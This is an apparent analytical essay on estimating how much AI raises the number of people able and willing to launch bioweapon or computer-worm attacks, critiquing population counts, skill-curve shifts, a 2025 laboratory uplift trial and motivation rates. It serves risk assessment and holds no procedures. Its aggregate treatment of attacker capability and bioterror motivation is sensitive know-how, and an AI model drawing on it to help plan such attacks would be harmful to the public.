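The RAND levels describe operations, and a leading state can also run a low-budget operation. To turn the levels into classes of attacker, Halstead and Righetti place each actor at the highest level it can reach, so one class can include very different attackers. Judged by budget alone, a hacker with $10,000 and one with $900,000 are both individual professionals, because neither can pay for a $1 million operation. This makes it less plausible that all attackers in a class are equally capable, as the worm model assumes.

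The counts come from a small survey by Halstead and Righetti, who warn that the numbers are uncertain. No more than 21 people answered in either round. At most eight were cybersecurity experts, recruited because they were easy to reach, and the others had good records in forecasting tournaments. Neither group was likely to know the number of professional hackers in the world to better than a factor of ten, which is the width of the range they gave.

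When criminals leave traces, a modeler can count them from the bottom up. Murray and colleagues count the groups capable of one kind of ransomware attack on small and medium-sized companies. They start with an estimated 700 affiliates, criminals who attack with ransomware supplied by others. They assume that about 200 of these are groups of around ten people. Of those groups, they assume 80 target companies of the right size, 32 of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, and about 10 of the 32 break in by the method in the scenario. Their 90% interval is 1 to 40 groups.

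The estimate of 200 groups falls within the survey's range of 100 to 1,000, although it covers only ransomware. But the starting figure of 700 is weak, because Murray and colleagues estimate that about 80 ransomware suppliers exist and add up affiliates for only eight of them. If the other 72 had ten affiliates each, the total would roughly double, and so would the final count. Both ends of the interval also start from 700, so the interval doesn't include any uncertainty about that number.

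### What the group boundaries hide

Persistence might predict an attacker's success better than education, wealth or initiative, but no census records it, whereas a degree is a convenient line between skill groups. Righetti estimates that the number of would-be attackers still working halves whenever the time spent doubles, so of 100 who put in a month, only about eight would last a year. Those eight may matter more than their qualifications suggest.

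Persistence also makes the groups harder to separate. Righetti considers efforts of up to two years because a science graduate who spent longer than that learning laboratory skills could have earned a doctorate instead.

People in the same skill group can have very different chances of success, which an average doesn't show. Righetti estimates that about 1% of the 20 million science graduates, or 200,000 people, could succeed in a laboratory today. The total would be the same if one million biology graduates each had a 20% chance and the other 19 million, including programmers and civil engineers, had none. A trial that recruited only biology students would then greatly overstate the whole group's ability, while one that recruited only programmers would find nobody capable. Modelers should check that a trial's participants resemble the whole group before applying its result to all 20 million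 people.

The pool can grow without any change in skill if equipment becomes cheaper. If the price fell from $100,000 to $10,000, the share of Americans who could afford the equipment would rise from about 50% to 75%, so the American part of the pool would grow by half. The effect would be greater abroad, because the world multiplier is low mainly because of poverty. With no cost barrier at all, the pool would include at least 435,000 × 25 × 11, or about 120 million, science graduates, and everyone else would number 4 million × 40 × 25, or 4 billion. These figures are crude, since they apply American trends in education to every country, but they show that far more people currently can't afford the equipment than can.

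Righetti mentions that AI might lower the financial barrier but uses the same population with and without AI. To include this effect, a modeler should separate it from price falls that would have happened anyway, which belong in the baseline. The modeler should also estimate separately what share of the newcomers are capable, because being able to afford a laboratory doesn't give someone the skill to use it.

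### Why Esvelt counts fewer people

Other published counts are much lower than 20 million. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, MIT biologist Esvelt (2021) put the number of actors with access to a credible pandemic weapon at zero, but expected thousands in the near future. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, published the following year, he predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have the information needed to cause a pandemic single-handedly. In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee that thousands could already make infectious viruses, including some thought likely to cause pandemics.

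These numbers differ partly because they use different criteria. The count of zero covers only people able to make a virus that there was good reason to believe would cause a pandemic. If such a virus became publicly known, everyone with the skill to make it would immediately join that count without learning anything else. The 2024 count is broader because it includes people able to make viruses that might not cause a pandemic today.

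Esvelt's method is similar to Righetti's, and Righetti cites its inputs from a 2022 Senate testimony. American universities award 125 doctorates in virology a year, about a third of the world's total, and Esvelt estimates that at least four times as many people with related degrees have similar skills. Multiplying 500 people a year by 20 cohorts and a world multiplier of 3 gives 30,000. Righetti counts about five times as many doctorates per year, or 150,000 in total, because the group includes people who might still need practice. Righetti then assumes that only about 20% could succeed in a laboratory, which also gives about 30,000. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Righetti chose the lower success rate partly to allow for the wider definition and used Esvelt's one-third share as a guide to the world multiplier.

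The larger difference is that Esvelt's calculation counts only experts, while Righetti also counts graduates and everyone else. Leaving out these less skilled groups matters little if almost none of their members could succeed, but it would hide most of the change if AI made many of them capable.

Righetti rates the available evidence as high for only two of the model's six factors, the number of actors and the deaths an epidemic would cause. The rating for the number of actors fits the degree statistics better than the judgments about money and the rest of the world. Even an exact count would not measure how dangerous a group is, because that also depends on the share of its members who are capable. Twenty million science graduates would include 200,000 capable people if 1 in 100 has the ability, and 2,000 if 1 in 10,000 does.

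## Estimating how many people AI makes capable

After estimating the size of each skill group, the modeler estimates what share of the group could carry out the attack, first with existing tools and then with help from the AI system.

### A curve and a threshold

Suppose everyone in a skill group had a score for their ability to carry out a given attack, and the scores formed a bell-shaped normal curve, with most people near the average and few far above or below it. The capable share is the part of the curve above the capability threshold. If AI raises everyone's score, the whole curve moves up the scale while the threshold stays where it is, so more people score above it.

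The usual unit for such a shift is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. About two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. In a group where 1% are capable, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. If AI adds 1.1 standard deviations to every score, the threshold is only 1.23 above the new average, and 11% of the group are capable. The general rule is

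**share with AI = Φ(Φ⁻¹(share without AI) + shift)**

where Φ converts a position on the curve into the share of people below it, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into a position. Any spreadsheet has both functions. Applying the same shift of 1.1 to all three of Righetti's groups gives:

| Group | Capable without AI | Capable with AI | Multiplied by | People added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 with a biology doctorate | 20% | 60% | 3 | 60,000 |
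| 20 million science graduates | 1% | 11% | 11 | 2 million |
| 200 million others | 0.05% | 1.4% | 28 | 2.7 million |

The same help multiplies the number of capable people most in the least skilled group, because hardly any of its members were above the threshold to begin with. The share who are capable rises most among the experts, by 40 percentage points, compared with little more than one point in the least skilled group. But the least skilled group has 200 million people and there are only 150,000 experts, so the same help adds over 2 million capable people to the first group and about 60,000 to the second.

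The last row is also the least reliable, because it depends on the exact shape of the curve's far end, which nobody has measured. A logistic curve looks much like a normal curve but has slightly thicker ends. If a modeler uses one and again chooses the shift that takes graduates from 1% to 11%, the third group rises only to 0.6%, and AI adds 1.1 million people from that group instead of 2.7 million.

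Another weak assumption is that AI helps everyone equally. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Righetti estimates that an AI system able to coach people through both laboratory and operational work would raise the three shares to 40%, 11% and 1%. On a normal curve, these increases correspond to shifts of about 0.6, 1.1 and 1.0. The experts gain the least in this estimate, which makes sense if they already know much of what the system could teach them.

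The threshold is also uncertain. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity specialists rely too much on attackers' inexperience. If they are right, the threshold is lower than most models assume. Moving it down by half a standard deviation would make 3.4% of science graduates capable today and 23% capable after the shift of 1.1. AI would then multiply the number of capable graduates by seven instead of eleven, but it would add 4 million of them instead of 2 million.

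### When an attack has several barriers

A single score is a simplification, because most attacks require several abilities. The experts Righetti interviewed compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, so no single obstacle stops everybody, and removing one wouldn't let everybody through.

Suppose an attack has three barriers and 21.5% of a group would pass each one. If success at one barrier is unrelated to success at the others, 1% of the group would pass all three. If AI help shifts the group by 1.1 standard deviations at one barrier, 62% would pass that barrier, but only 2.9% would pass all three. With the same help at two barriers, 8% would pass all three, and with help at every barrier, 24% would. An AI system that is equally good at every part of the work could therefore make many times more people capable than one that is good at only a single part.

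Completely removing one barrier can multiply the number of capable people by at most one divided by the share who already pass it. If half of the graduates who succeed in the laboratory would also manage the operational part, perfect operational advice could at most double the number who can do both. Since only about 1% succeed in the laboratory, help there could in principle multiply the number a hundredfold.

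If one underlying ability decides success at every barrier, only the hardest barrier limits the number of capable attackers, and help with the easier ones does not add any. Computer worms may be close to this case. Halstead and Righetti, and most of the people they surveyed, think that developing the powerful kind of exploit such a worm needs is much harder than the rest of the work, often by a factor of ten or more. A modeler can reasonably treat that skill as the threshold.

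In the largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices, run in 2025, participants had to make a plan on a computer and then carry it out by hand, so the trial measured two barriers within one task. Of the 77 people with access to large language models, 60 requested materials and 12 finished. According to the trial's original coding, 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials, so hands-on skill appeared to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used a workable plan. The success rate at the hands-on step was therefore up to 41%, about double what the original coding implied.

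A better model could double the success rate at a physical task without improving anyone's manual skill. If a newer model gave all 60 people a workable plan, and 41% of them then succeeded, 25 would finish the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who plan badly may also be worse at the lab work.

### How long people keep trying

A would-be attacker's chance of success depends on persistence as well as skill. Righetti estimates that, of the people who put in at least one month, 32% last three months, 16% last six months, 8% last a year and 4% last two years. These figures are uncertain, and the 90% interval for the one-year figure is 2% to 30%. Righetti based them mainly on past terrorist plots and a survey, and used studies of diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships as a rough check.

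The survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, covered 46 subject experts and 22 superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median respondent thought that a science graduate would have a 0.8% chance of making a virus in the laboratory after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. Combining these chances with the persistence estimates for 1,000 graduates who start work gives:

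| When they stop | People | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 3 months | 680 | About zero | 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 160 | 0.8% | 1.3 |
| 6 to 12 months | 80 | 3.5% | 2.8 |
| After 12 months or more | 80 | 7% | 5.6 |

The total is just under ten successes, or about 1%, which is Righetti's central estimate for the group. More than half come from the 8% of people who work for at least a year. Righetti calculates that 63% of successes come from those who last a year and 85% from those who last at least six months.

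This makes a large increase harder to achieve than it may seem. Even if AI enabled all 80 of the most persistent people to succeed, the total would be only 84 in 1,000, or 8.4%. To reach the 11% in Righetti's scenario, AI would also have to help people who would otherwise give up after a few months, either by making them succeed sooner or by persuading them to continue. If AI kept everyone working twice as long, perhaps because they could see some progress, the success rate would double to about 2% with no gain in skill.

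### What experts estimate

Direct evidence on the capable share is scarce. Righetti found only one earlier numerical estimate, in a 2024 report by Rose and colleagues. The 12 independent experts they asked put the chance of success at 0 to 5% for novices and 55 to 75% for highly skilled people. Righetti also made a rough calculation from error rates in other kinds of technical work.

| Basis of the estimate | Biology doctorate | Science graduate |
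|---|---|---|
| Twelve experts, 2024 | 55–75% | 0–5% |
| Survey of experts and superforecasters | 11% | 1% |
| Error rates in other technical work | 13% | 0.02% |
| Righetti's central value and 90% interval | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) |

The first two rows may differ less on experts than they appear to. The survey figure includes people who give up early, while a judgment about what a highly skilled person could do may assume they keep going. Multiplying a 65% success rate by a separate factor for persistence could therefore give a similar total to using 11% alone. Multiplying 11% by a persistence factor would count the same dropouts twice.

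For graduates, the interval from 0.1% to 4% means that between 20,000 and 800,000 people were capable before AI. The third group adds 100,000 at Righetti's estimate of 0.05%, or 200,000 at the 0.1% in the summary table. The uncertainty about how many people are capable today is therefore as large as many of the effects modelers want to attribute to AI.

### What happened in the laboratory

Randomized trials can replace some of these guesses with measurements. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a 2025 trial that compared 77 people who had language models and the internet with 76 who had only the internet. Most participants were undergraduates, half of them studied something related to biology, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together represented the work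 of making a virus. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference is about −1 percentage point, with an interval from roughly −10 to +7. The data are therefore compatible with AI having no effect, but also with AI doubling the success rate.

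The trial was too small to distinguish these possibilities because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the success rate they saw without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which gave a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) and a 1.32-fold improvement on the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35). These estimates suggest a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

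The trial also tested some beliefs about hands-on skill. With only the internet, 55% of people succeeded at one core task that experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher, which supports Jia and colleagues' argument. The other two core tasks were much harder than expected. A modeler who treats laboratory skill as a single barrier could therefore draw opposite conclusions from different parts of the trial.

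Forecasters had expected a larger effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a median forecast of 12% success without language models and 27% with them. Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. After seeing the result, forecasters predicted that 7% of people with language models would succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. These predictions may be too low, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back.

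### From a trial result to a head count

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term, partly because the word doesn't specify which quantity a study measured. An estimate of how many people AI makes capable can change severalfold depending on which quantity it uses. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to 17%, a gain of 12 percentage points and a ratio of 3.4. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) instead of the accuracy rates.

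These are shares of questions, not shares of people, so they can't provide a head count directly. But suppose a trial found that the share of people who could carry out an attack rose from 5% to 17%, and a modeler wanted to apply this to 20 million graduates of whom 1% are capable now. The answer depends on what the modeler holds constant:

| What carries over from the trial | Capable share with AI | Graduates added |
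|---|---|---|
| Gain of 12 percentage points | 13% | 2.4 million |
| Normal-curve shift of 0.69 | 5.1% | 820,000 |
| Odds ratio of 4.16 | 4.0% | 610,000 |
| Ratio of 3.4 | 3.4% | 480,000 |

All four methods agree if the trial's participants start at the same success rate as the target group. Adding percentage points is risky for a target group with a lower starting rate, because it assumes that the same share of people is within reach of the threshold as in the trial. Multiplying by a ratio can give impossible results for a group with a higher starting rate. For example, a ratio of 8 would make 160% of experts capable if they start at 20%. The curve and the odds ratio are safer when the starting rates differ, and the gap between their answers gives some idea of the uncertainty.

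Multiplying 200,000 capable graduates by the 2025 trial's pooled ratio of 1.32 adds 64,000 people, and using the top of the ratio's interval adds 270,000. The top of the interval for the raw difference, 7 percentage points, would add 1.4 million. A modeler who enters zero because the trial found no significant effect discards these estimates.

Volunteers also differ from would-be attackers. The trial's organizers paid participants by the hour, and participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. But 39 four-hour sessions amount to only about four weeks of full-time work, close to the minimum that Righetti counts as an attempt. A committed attacker could continue for a year, while a less committed one might quit long before a paid volunteer would. Half the volunteers also studied biology-related subjects, so they were probably better prepared than science graduates in general. The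 researchers found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI, but they had enough successes to check this for only one task.

Trial conditions were easier than reality in some ways and harder in others. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, provided a working laboratory and supplies, simplified some of the work and let participants do each task separately. The simplified tasks may help explain why 6.6% of novices could succeed with only the internet, while the survey's median estimate for graduates was 0.8% after three months. But participants could not ask another person for help or study the tasks at home. Many also made little use of the AI, and 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong. One of the trial's researchers, writing for the AI evaluation organization METR, concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials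 overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world (METR (2026)).

The trial's results also go out of date, which is a more predictable problem. Companies released four new frontier models during the trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended in August 2025. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that companies can repeat for every model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million. Until someone repeats it, a modeler has to use judgment to adjust its result upward for newer models.

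The trial used AI models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Its result is therefore the right input for a risk model with a separate factor for access. If a later trial left the safeguards on, its result would already reflect refusals, and multiplying by an access factor would count them twice.

Even a perfect conversion gives only the number of capable people, and risk need not grow in proportion to that number. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat trial in which 25% of people succeeded with language models and 5% without. The median forecast for the annual chance of a large outbreak caused by humans rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. It roughly doubled, although novices in the imagined trial succeeded five times as often with language models. The smaller increase in risk is plausible because the forecast also covered laboratory accidents and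 because some of the risk comes from experts, whom a trial of novices doesn't measure.

### Two thresholds and the people they imply

GovAI's two reports each propose a test result that should worry companies. Righetti's threshold for laboratory help is a randomized trial in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus of a certain difficulty, from start to finish, within three months. Ten percent of the group's 20 million people is 2 million, or 1 to 4 million across the interval for the group's size. The scenario also has a threshold for operational help, which is met if AI enables graduates to write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average.

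Righetti estimates that crossing both thresholds would also raise the number of people able to do both the laboratory and the operational work, from 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) to 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million). The intervals overlap, but this doesn't mean that the increase itself is in doubt, because much of the uncertainty, such as uncertainty about the size of each group, affects both figures in the same direction.

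A 10-point gain in a trial might not mean a 10-point gain among would-be attackers. Righetti's summary table adds the whole gain, raising the share of capable graduates from 1% to 11%. But the same report estimates that only 32% of people who start would still be working after three months. If AI added 10 points among those people and nothing among those who quit earlier, the gain for the whole group would be 3.2 points, or 640,000 people instead of 2 million. People who continued for longer might gain more than 10 points, which would close part of the gap. A trial that recorded when each participant succeeded, not just how many did, would allow a better estimate.

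The 2025 trial gives some reason to think that mid-2025 models were below this threshold. The top of its interval was 7 points, and the work was easier than the threshold requires, although participants also had less time. Models have since improved, so current ones could have crossed it.

The threshold in Halstead and Righetti's worm model, at which AI enables 25% of individual professional hackers to develop the necessary exploit, implies 2,500 to 25,000 capable people. Unlike the biology threshold, it is unclear about whether the 25% excludes hackers who could already do this without AI. If 5% of hackers could, AI would add only 2,000 to 20,000 capable people. The threshold also assumes three months of full-time work, which is a lot for someone acting alone. If hackers gave up as quickly as Righetti expects bioterrorists to, only about a third would finish.

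The threshold also leaves out hobbyists, who number about a million. Suppose that 1% of professionals and 0.01% of hobbyists could develop such an exploit today. The shift that raises the share of professionals from 1% to 25% would raise the share of hobbyists to 1.9%, or about 19,000 people, almost as many as the upper figure for professionals. The starting rates are invented, but the example shows that a result for one group can imply a large increase in another that nobody tested.

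For cyberattacks, the survey's forecasts of when AI would cross the threshold already look too late. The median cybersecurity expert expected it in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both groups answered between July 2025 and January 2026, when the best models were good at finding software flaws but weak at turning them into working exploits. Exploit development improved dramatically in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts conservative.

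They still judge that AI had not met their threshold when they wrote, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. But they had not studied its exploit abilities in depth, and they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model of the same level, without safeguards, would be enough. Their judgment is therefore based more on access than on ability. A modeler should record the two separately, because the number of capable hackers could jump on the day such a model became available, even without further technical progress.

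Forecasters thus overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory and underestimated how soon it would become good at writing exploits. One likely reason is that a person in a laboratory still has to do the physical work, while an AI system can do much of a hacker's work itself. The skill curve doesn't describe that kind of hacking well. If a system can develop an exploit with little human help, the hacker's own skill score hardly matters, and the share of people who are capable could approach the share who can get access to the system and are willing to run it.

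## Estimating how many capable people would attack

Most people who could carry out an attack never will, so the modeler needs a motivation rate, the share of capable people who try in a given year. Crime statistics are a good guide to this rate for ordinary murder. Americans commit 5 to 8 homicides per 100,000 people each year. But no terrorist has caused an epidemic, so Righetti estimated the motivation rate for that kind of attack from similar events.

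### Counting similar events

The estimate depends first on what counts as trying. Some people might say in a survey that a pandemic would be a good thing, fewer would press a button to start one, and fewer still would begin working towards one unprompted. Righetti counts only people who put in at least a month's effort, which limits the count to the last group.

The modeler next looks for reference classes, which are sets of similar events that have happened often enough to count. Dividing the number of events in a class by the number of people who could have caused them, and by the number of years, gives a yearly rate per capable person. The modeler then raises or lowers that rate depending on whether the unprecedented event seems more common or rarer than the events in the class.

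The closest reference class is past pursuit of unconventional weapons. A database of such plots lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and about half of those whose education is known had a degree. With 21 million graduates over 30 years, the rate is

**6.5 ÷ (21 million × 30) ≈ 0.01 per million people per year**

Most of these people may not have wanted an epidemic, which makes the rate too high, but many plots probably never reached the database, which makes it too low. Righetti assumes that the two errors roughly cancel. The other reference classes give very different rates:

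| Reference class | Basis | Rate per million people per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of biological agents | 13 cases, half by graduates | 0.01 |
| Groups that might have chosen a contagious weapon | About 2.5 cases, 1970–2024 | 0.002 |
| Plots against US presidents | 32 since the Second World War | 0.1 as published, 0.002 if recalculated |
| Public mass shootings in the US | 158, 1976–2018 | 0.015 |
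| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 6, 1970–2024 | 0.3 |
| Extreme beliefs × readiness to act | Online communities and opinion polls | 0.0005 |
| Survey answers for non-experts | 46 experts, 22 superforecasters | 0.1 |
| Survey answers for biology doctorates | Same survey | 10 |

The presidential figure appears to contain a mistake. In the main text, Righetti divides the 32 plots by 400 million person-years (one person for one year each) and gets about 0.1 per million. But an average of 175 million adults over nearly 80 years is about 14 billion person-years, or roughly one plot per 400 million person-years. An appendix to the same report gives this lower rate. The difference matters because Righetti treats attempts at epidemic terrorism and these plots as about equally common.

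The only strong case in the second row is Aum Shinrikyo, and the possible cases include al-Qaeda and Islamic State. All three are larger organizations than the model covers. They are evidence that the motive exists, but not of how often people acting alone have it.

The belief-based estimate starts with about 330,000 American adults who might hold views, such as hatred of humanity or hope for an apocalypse, that in their extreme form could justify causing an epidemic. Perhaps 27,000 of them would accept violence. To estimate how many would act, Righetti looks at other violent causes, where the share of supporters who act in a given year ranges from 1 in 6,000 (Americans joining foreign jihadist groups) to 1 in 600,000 (far-right killings). At 1 in 60,000, about 0.45 of the 27,000 would act each year. If a little under a quarter of those chose a pandemic, there would be 0.1 attempts a year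 among 210 million adults, or one per decade.

Every step in that calculation is weak, especially the first, which compares the sizes of internet forums whose members may be joking. Righetti thinks the result is too low overall because it covers only a few ideologies and some attackers have no ideology. For example, the man who tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 had no clear political motive.

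The survey answers are much higher. Respondents estimated what share of each group would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to make a contagious weapon meant to kill more than 10,000 people. Two answered 1 in 1,000, which would mean 150 people a year among biology doctorates alone. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question and gives the survey less weight than the reference classes. People also find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart. One in 100,000 and one in 10 million both feel like "almost never", but the first means a hundred times as many attackers.

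### The rates for each skill group

Righetti settles on 0.3 attempts per million people per year for biology doctorates, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. To see what these rates imply, one can multiply them by the number of people who could do both the laboratory and the operational work without AI. The head counts below use Righetti's central estimates, with operational success rates of 65% for doctorates and 26% for the others:

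| Group | Capable people | Attempts per million per year (90% interval) | Expected attempts per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 19,500 | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.59 |
| Science graduates | 52,000 | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.16 |
| Everyone else | 26,000 | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) | 0.03 |
| Total | 97,500 | | 0.77 |

This is about one attempt by a capable attacker every 130 years. Righetti's own simulation gives a 1% chance per year, with an interval from 0.1% to 8%. People with doctorates make up a fifth of the capable people but three-quarters of the expected attempts, so the result depends heavily on how willing a fairly small number of trained biologists are to attempt an attack.

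The rate for graduates looks high given the evidence for it. It is three times the rate from past biological plots and twice the rate of public mass shootings in the United States, although Righetti judges epidemic terrorism to be more than ten times rarer than mass shootings. Part of the gap is justified, because the shootings were completed attacks, while the motivation rate also includes people who work for a month and give up. Unrecorded plots could explain some of the rest. But the average of the reference classes in the appendix is one in a billion (0.001 per million), a thirtieth of the model's rate for graduates. If that rate applied to all 97,500 capable people, there would be one attempt every 10,000 years.

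Other people who have studied the question don't agree that the rate should be lower. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and gave their own values. The median superforecaster put the rate for graduates between 0.01 and 1 per million, about three times higher than Righetti's interval. But the reviewers had seen Righetti's reasoning, so this isn't independent support.

One reason to give experts a higher rate is that people who work with viruses are more aware that such an attack is possible. Another is that they are more likely to succeed, and a three-month project with a 20% chance of success is more tempting than a year-long project with a 1% chance.

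The best-known example of a dangerous expert is Bruce Ivins, an American anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected of mailing the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. One such case among 150,000 doctorates over 30 years would be a rate of about 0.2 per million per year, close to the rate Righetti chose. But a rate based on one case could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Anthrax also does not spread from person to person, and Ivins's suspected motive was to win support for an anthrax vaccine program. So although the case is good evidence that an expert can misuse a laboratory, it does little to show that experts want to kill on a large scale.

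### How rare is the wish to cause an epidemic?

Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed agreed that very few people currently want to cause an epidemic. They disagreed about whether this is because the idea appeals to almost nobody or because almost nobody thinks they could do it.

Those who think the motive itself is rare point out that most terrorists want publicity or political concessions. A bomb or an assassination serves those aims with far less work. A contagious disease would also kill the attacker's own supporters, which may be why al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread. Terrorists also tend to be cautious about new methods. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the September 11 attacks because of its scale and complexity. Lone attackers usually choose simpler plots than groups do. COVID-19 showed how much damage a virus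 can do, but it doesn't seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons.

This evidence is strongest for organizations, which have members, sympathizers and territory to lose. Lone attackers have fewer people to protect and nobody to overrule them. *Behavior Associations in Lone-Actor Terrorists* (2020) classified 152 lone attackers since September 11 by their behavior at the scene. The largest group was 54 "maximum damagers", who typically attacked civilians and killed many people. Another 64 were symbolic attackers or attention seekers, who typically killed few or none. So a substantial minority of lone attackers seem to want as many victims as possible, though someone willing to shoot dozens of strangers may still not want to start an epidemic that could reach their own family.

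A few people have wanted something closer to that. Some apocalyptic groups hope to bring about the end of the world, some radical environmentalists would welcome a much smaller human population, and some people believe that ending human life would prevent suffering. Experts told Righetti that Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski, who mailed bombs to protest industrial society, might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been available to them. Someone who wants humanity to end has little reason to blow up a train, because it would cause suffering without advancing that goal. Such people could therefore be missing from the record of past terrorism even if they would act once they had the means.

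The public record may also omit plots that did happen. American police forces have no general duty to report ideologically motivated plots they stop, and they may keep some secret. For one poison, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts were confident that more than ten people a year intended to use it. If epidemic plots were equally underreported, the rate of 0.01 from past biological cases would become 0.3. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio, though, because a poison is much easier to make than a virus and attracts people with ordinary grudges.

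The motivation to attack also rises and falls over time. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 a year in the 2010s, and people with no connection to a group carried out half of them. A 30-year average would have underestimated the peak and overestimated the years before it. An estimate for next year therefore needs a wider interval than the long-run average would suggest.

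The case for rarity has better evidence because it is based on what terrorists have chosen to do. The case for hidden motives mainly explains how those choices could be misleading. It justifies an interval that extends well above the historical rate, but not any particular estimate within it. Government agencies with secret records of failed plots could probably narrow the interval more than further public research would.

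### What happened when computer worms were easy to make

Willingness to attack is easier to observe for computer worms, because many people were once able to launch them. Halstead and Righetti use a list of 17 major worms compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. Thirteen appeared between 1999 and 2004. Only two more appeared before 2017, in 2007 and 2008, and both came from organized criminal groups.

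Many of the early worms needed little skill. ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million computers in 2000, took one person an estimated two weeks to make. From 2003, Microsoft introduced email filtering and, explicitly in response to worms, regular security updates. After it changed the default settings in 2004, the share of Windows XP users with up-to-date software rose from 5% to 90%. Major worms by individuals then disappeared from the list. Since people's characters presumably didn't change that quickly, Halstead and Righetti conclude that many would still release worms if they could.

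This conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thinner than 13 cases would suggest. Halstead and Righetti confidently attribute only three of the early worms to individuals (Melissa, ILOVEYOU and Sasser). Individuals probably wrote five more, a group wrote one, and the type of author is unknown for the other four. Weaker motives may also explain some of the decline, because several worm authors faced criminal charges and thieves found they could make more money from carefully chosen victims.

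The second part of the natural experiment began on April 14, 2017, when the National Security Agency's exploits leaked. North Korea's WannaCry struck four weeks later, and Russia's NotPetya followed on June 27. No other major worm had appeared since 2008, so the leak seems to have removed a real obstacle.

But these two attacks are weak evidence of how willing individuals would be to attack if they could. States carried out both, and both projects had begun before the leak. Researchers found an early version of WannaCry in February 2017, and work on NotPetya started in December 2016. Russia's hackers may even have had the exploits before they became public.

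EternalRocks, released a month after the leak, is the most relevant worm for judging what individuals would do. It used seven of the stolen tools, compared with two in WannaCry, but had no destructive function and did no serious harm. Its developer shut it down within weeks after journalists noticed it. Nobody knows who was behind it or how skilled they were. If it was the work of an individual, at least one person who could build a dangerous worm chose not to make it destructive. Halstead and Righetti instead argue that individuals released no destructive worms in 2017 mainly because they lacked the ability, since building a worm was still hard even with the leaked exploits and Microsoft had already released a security update. We can't tell from the events of 2017 whether ability or willingness was the main constraint.

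### From worm counts to a rate

Halstead and Righetti estimate that individuals released between four and nine destructively motivated worms in the early period, or one every 0.7 to 1.5 years. The motivation rate also depends on how many people were capable at the time, which nobody knows. The rate would be about 1 per million per year if there were a million capable people, and about 70 to 150 per million per year if there were only 10,000.

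The willingness estimates for today's attackers avoid this problem because each describes a whole class, but the formula for the chance of at least one attack converts them into rates. The last column does this for Halstead and Righetti's own figures:

| Class | Estimated number | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Implied attacks per million actors per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
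| Hobbyists | 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% | 5 |
| Individual professionals | 10,000–100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% | 20–200 |
| Organized groups | 100–1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% | 40–400 |
| Strong cyber states | 10–50 | 4% | 57% | 18% | 800–4,000 |
| Leading cyber states | About 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% | 6,000 |

In Halstead and Righetti's figures, willingness per actor rises with sophistication. The more sophisticated classes look less willing only because they contain fewer actors.

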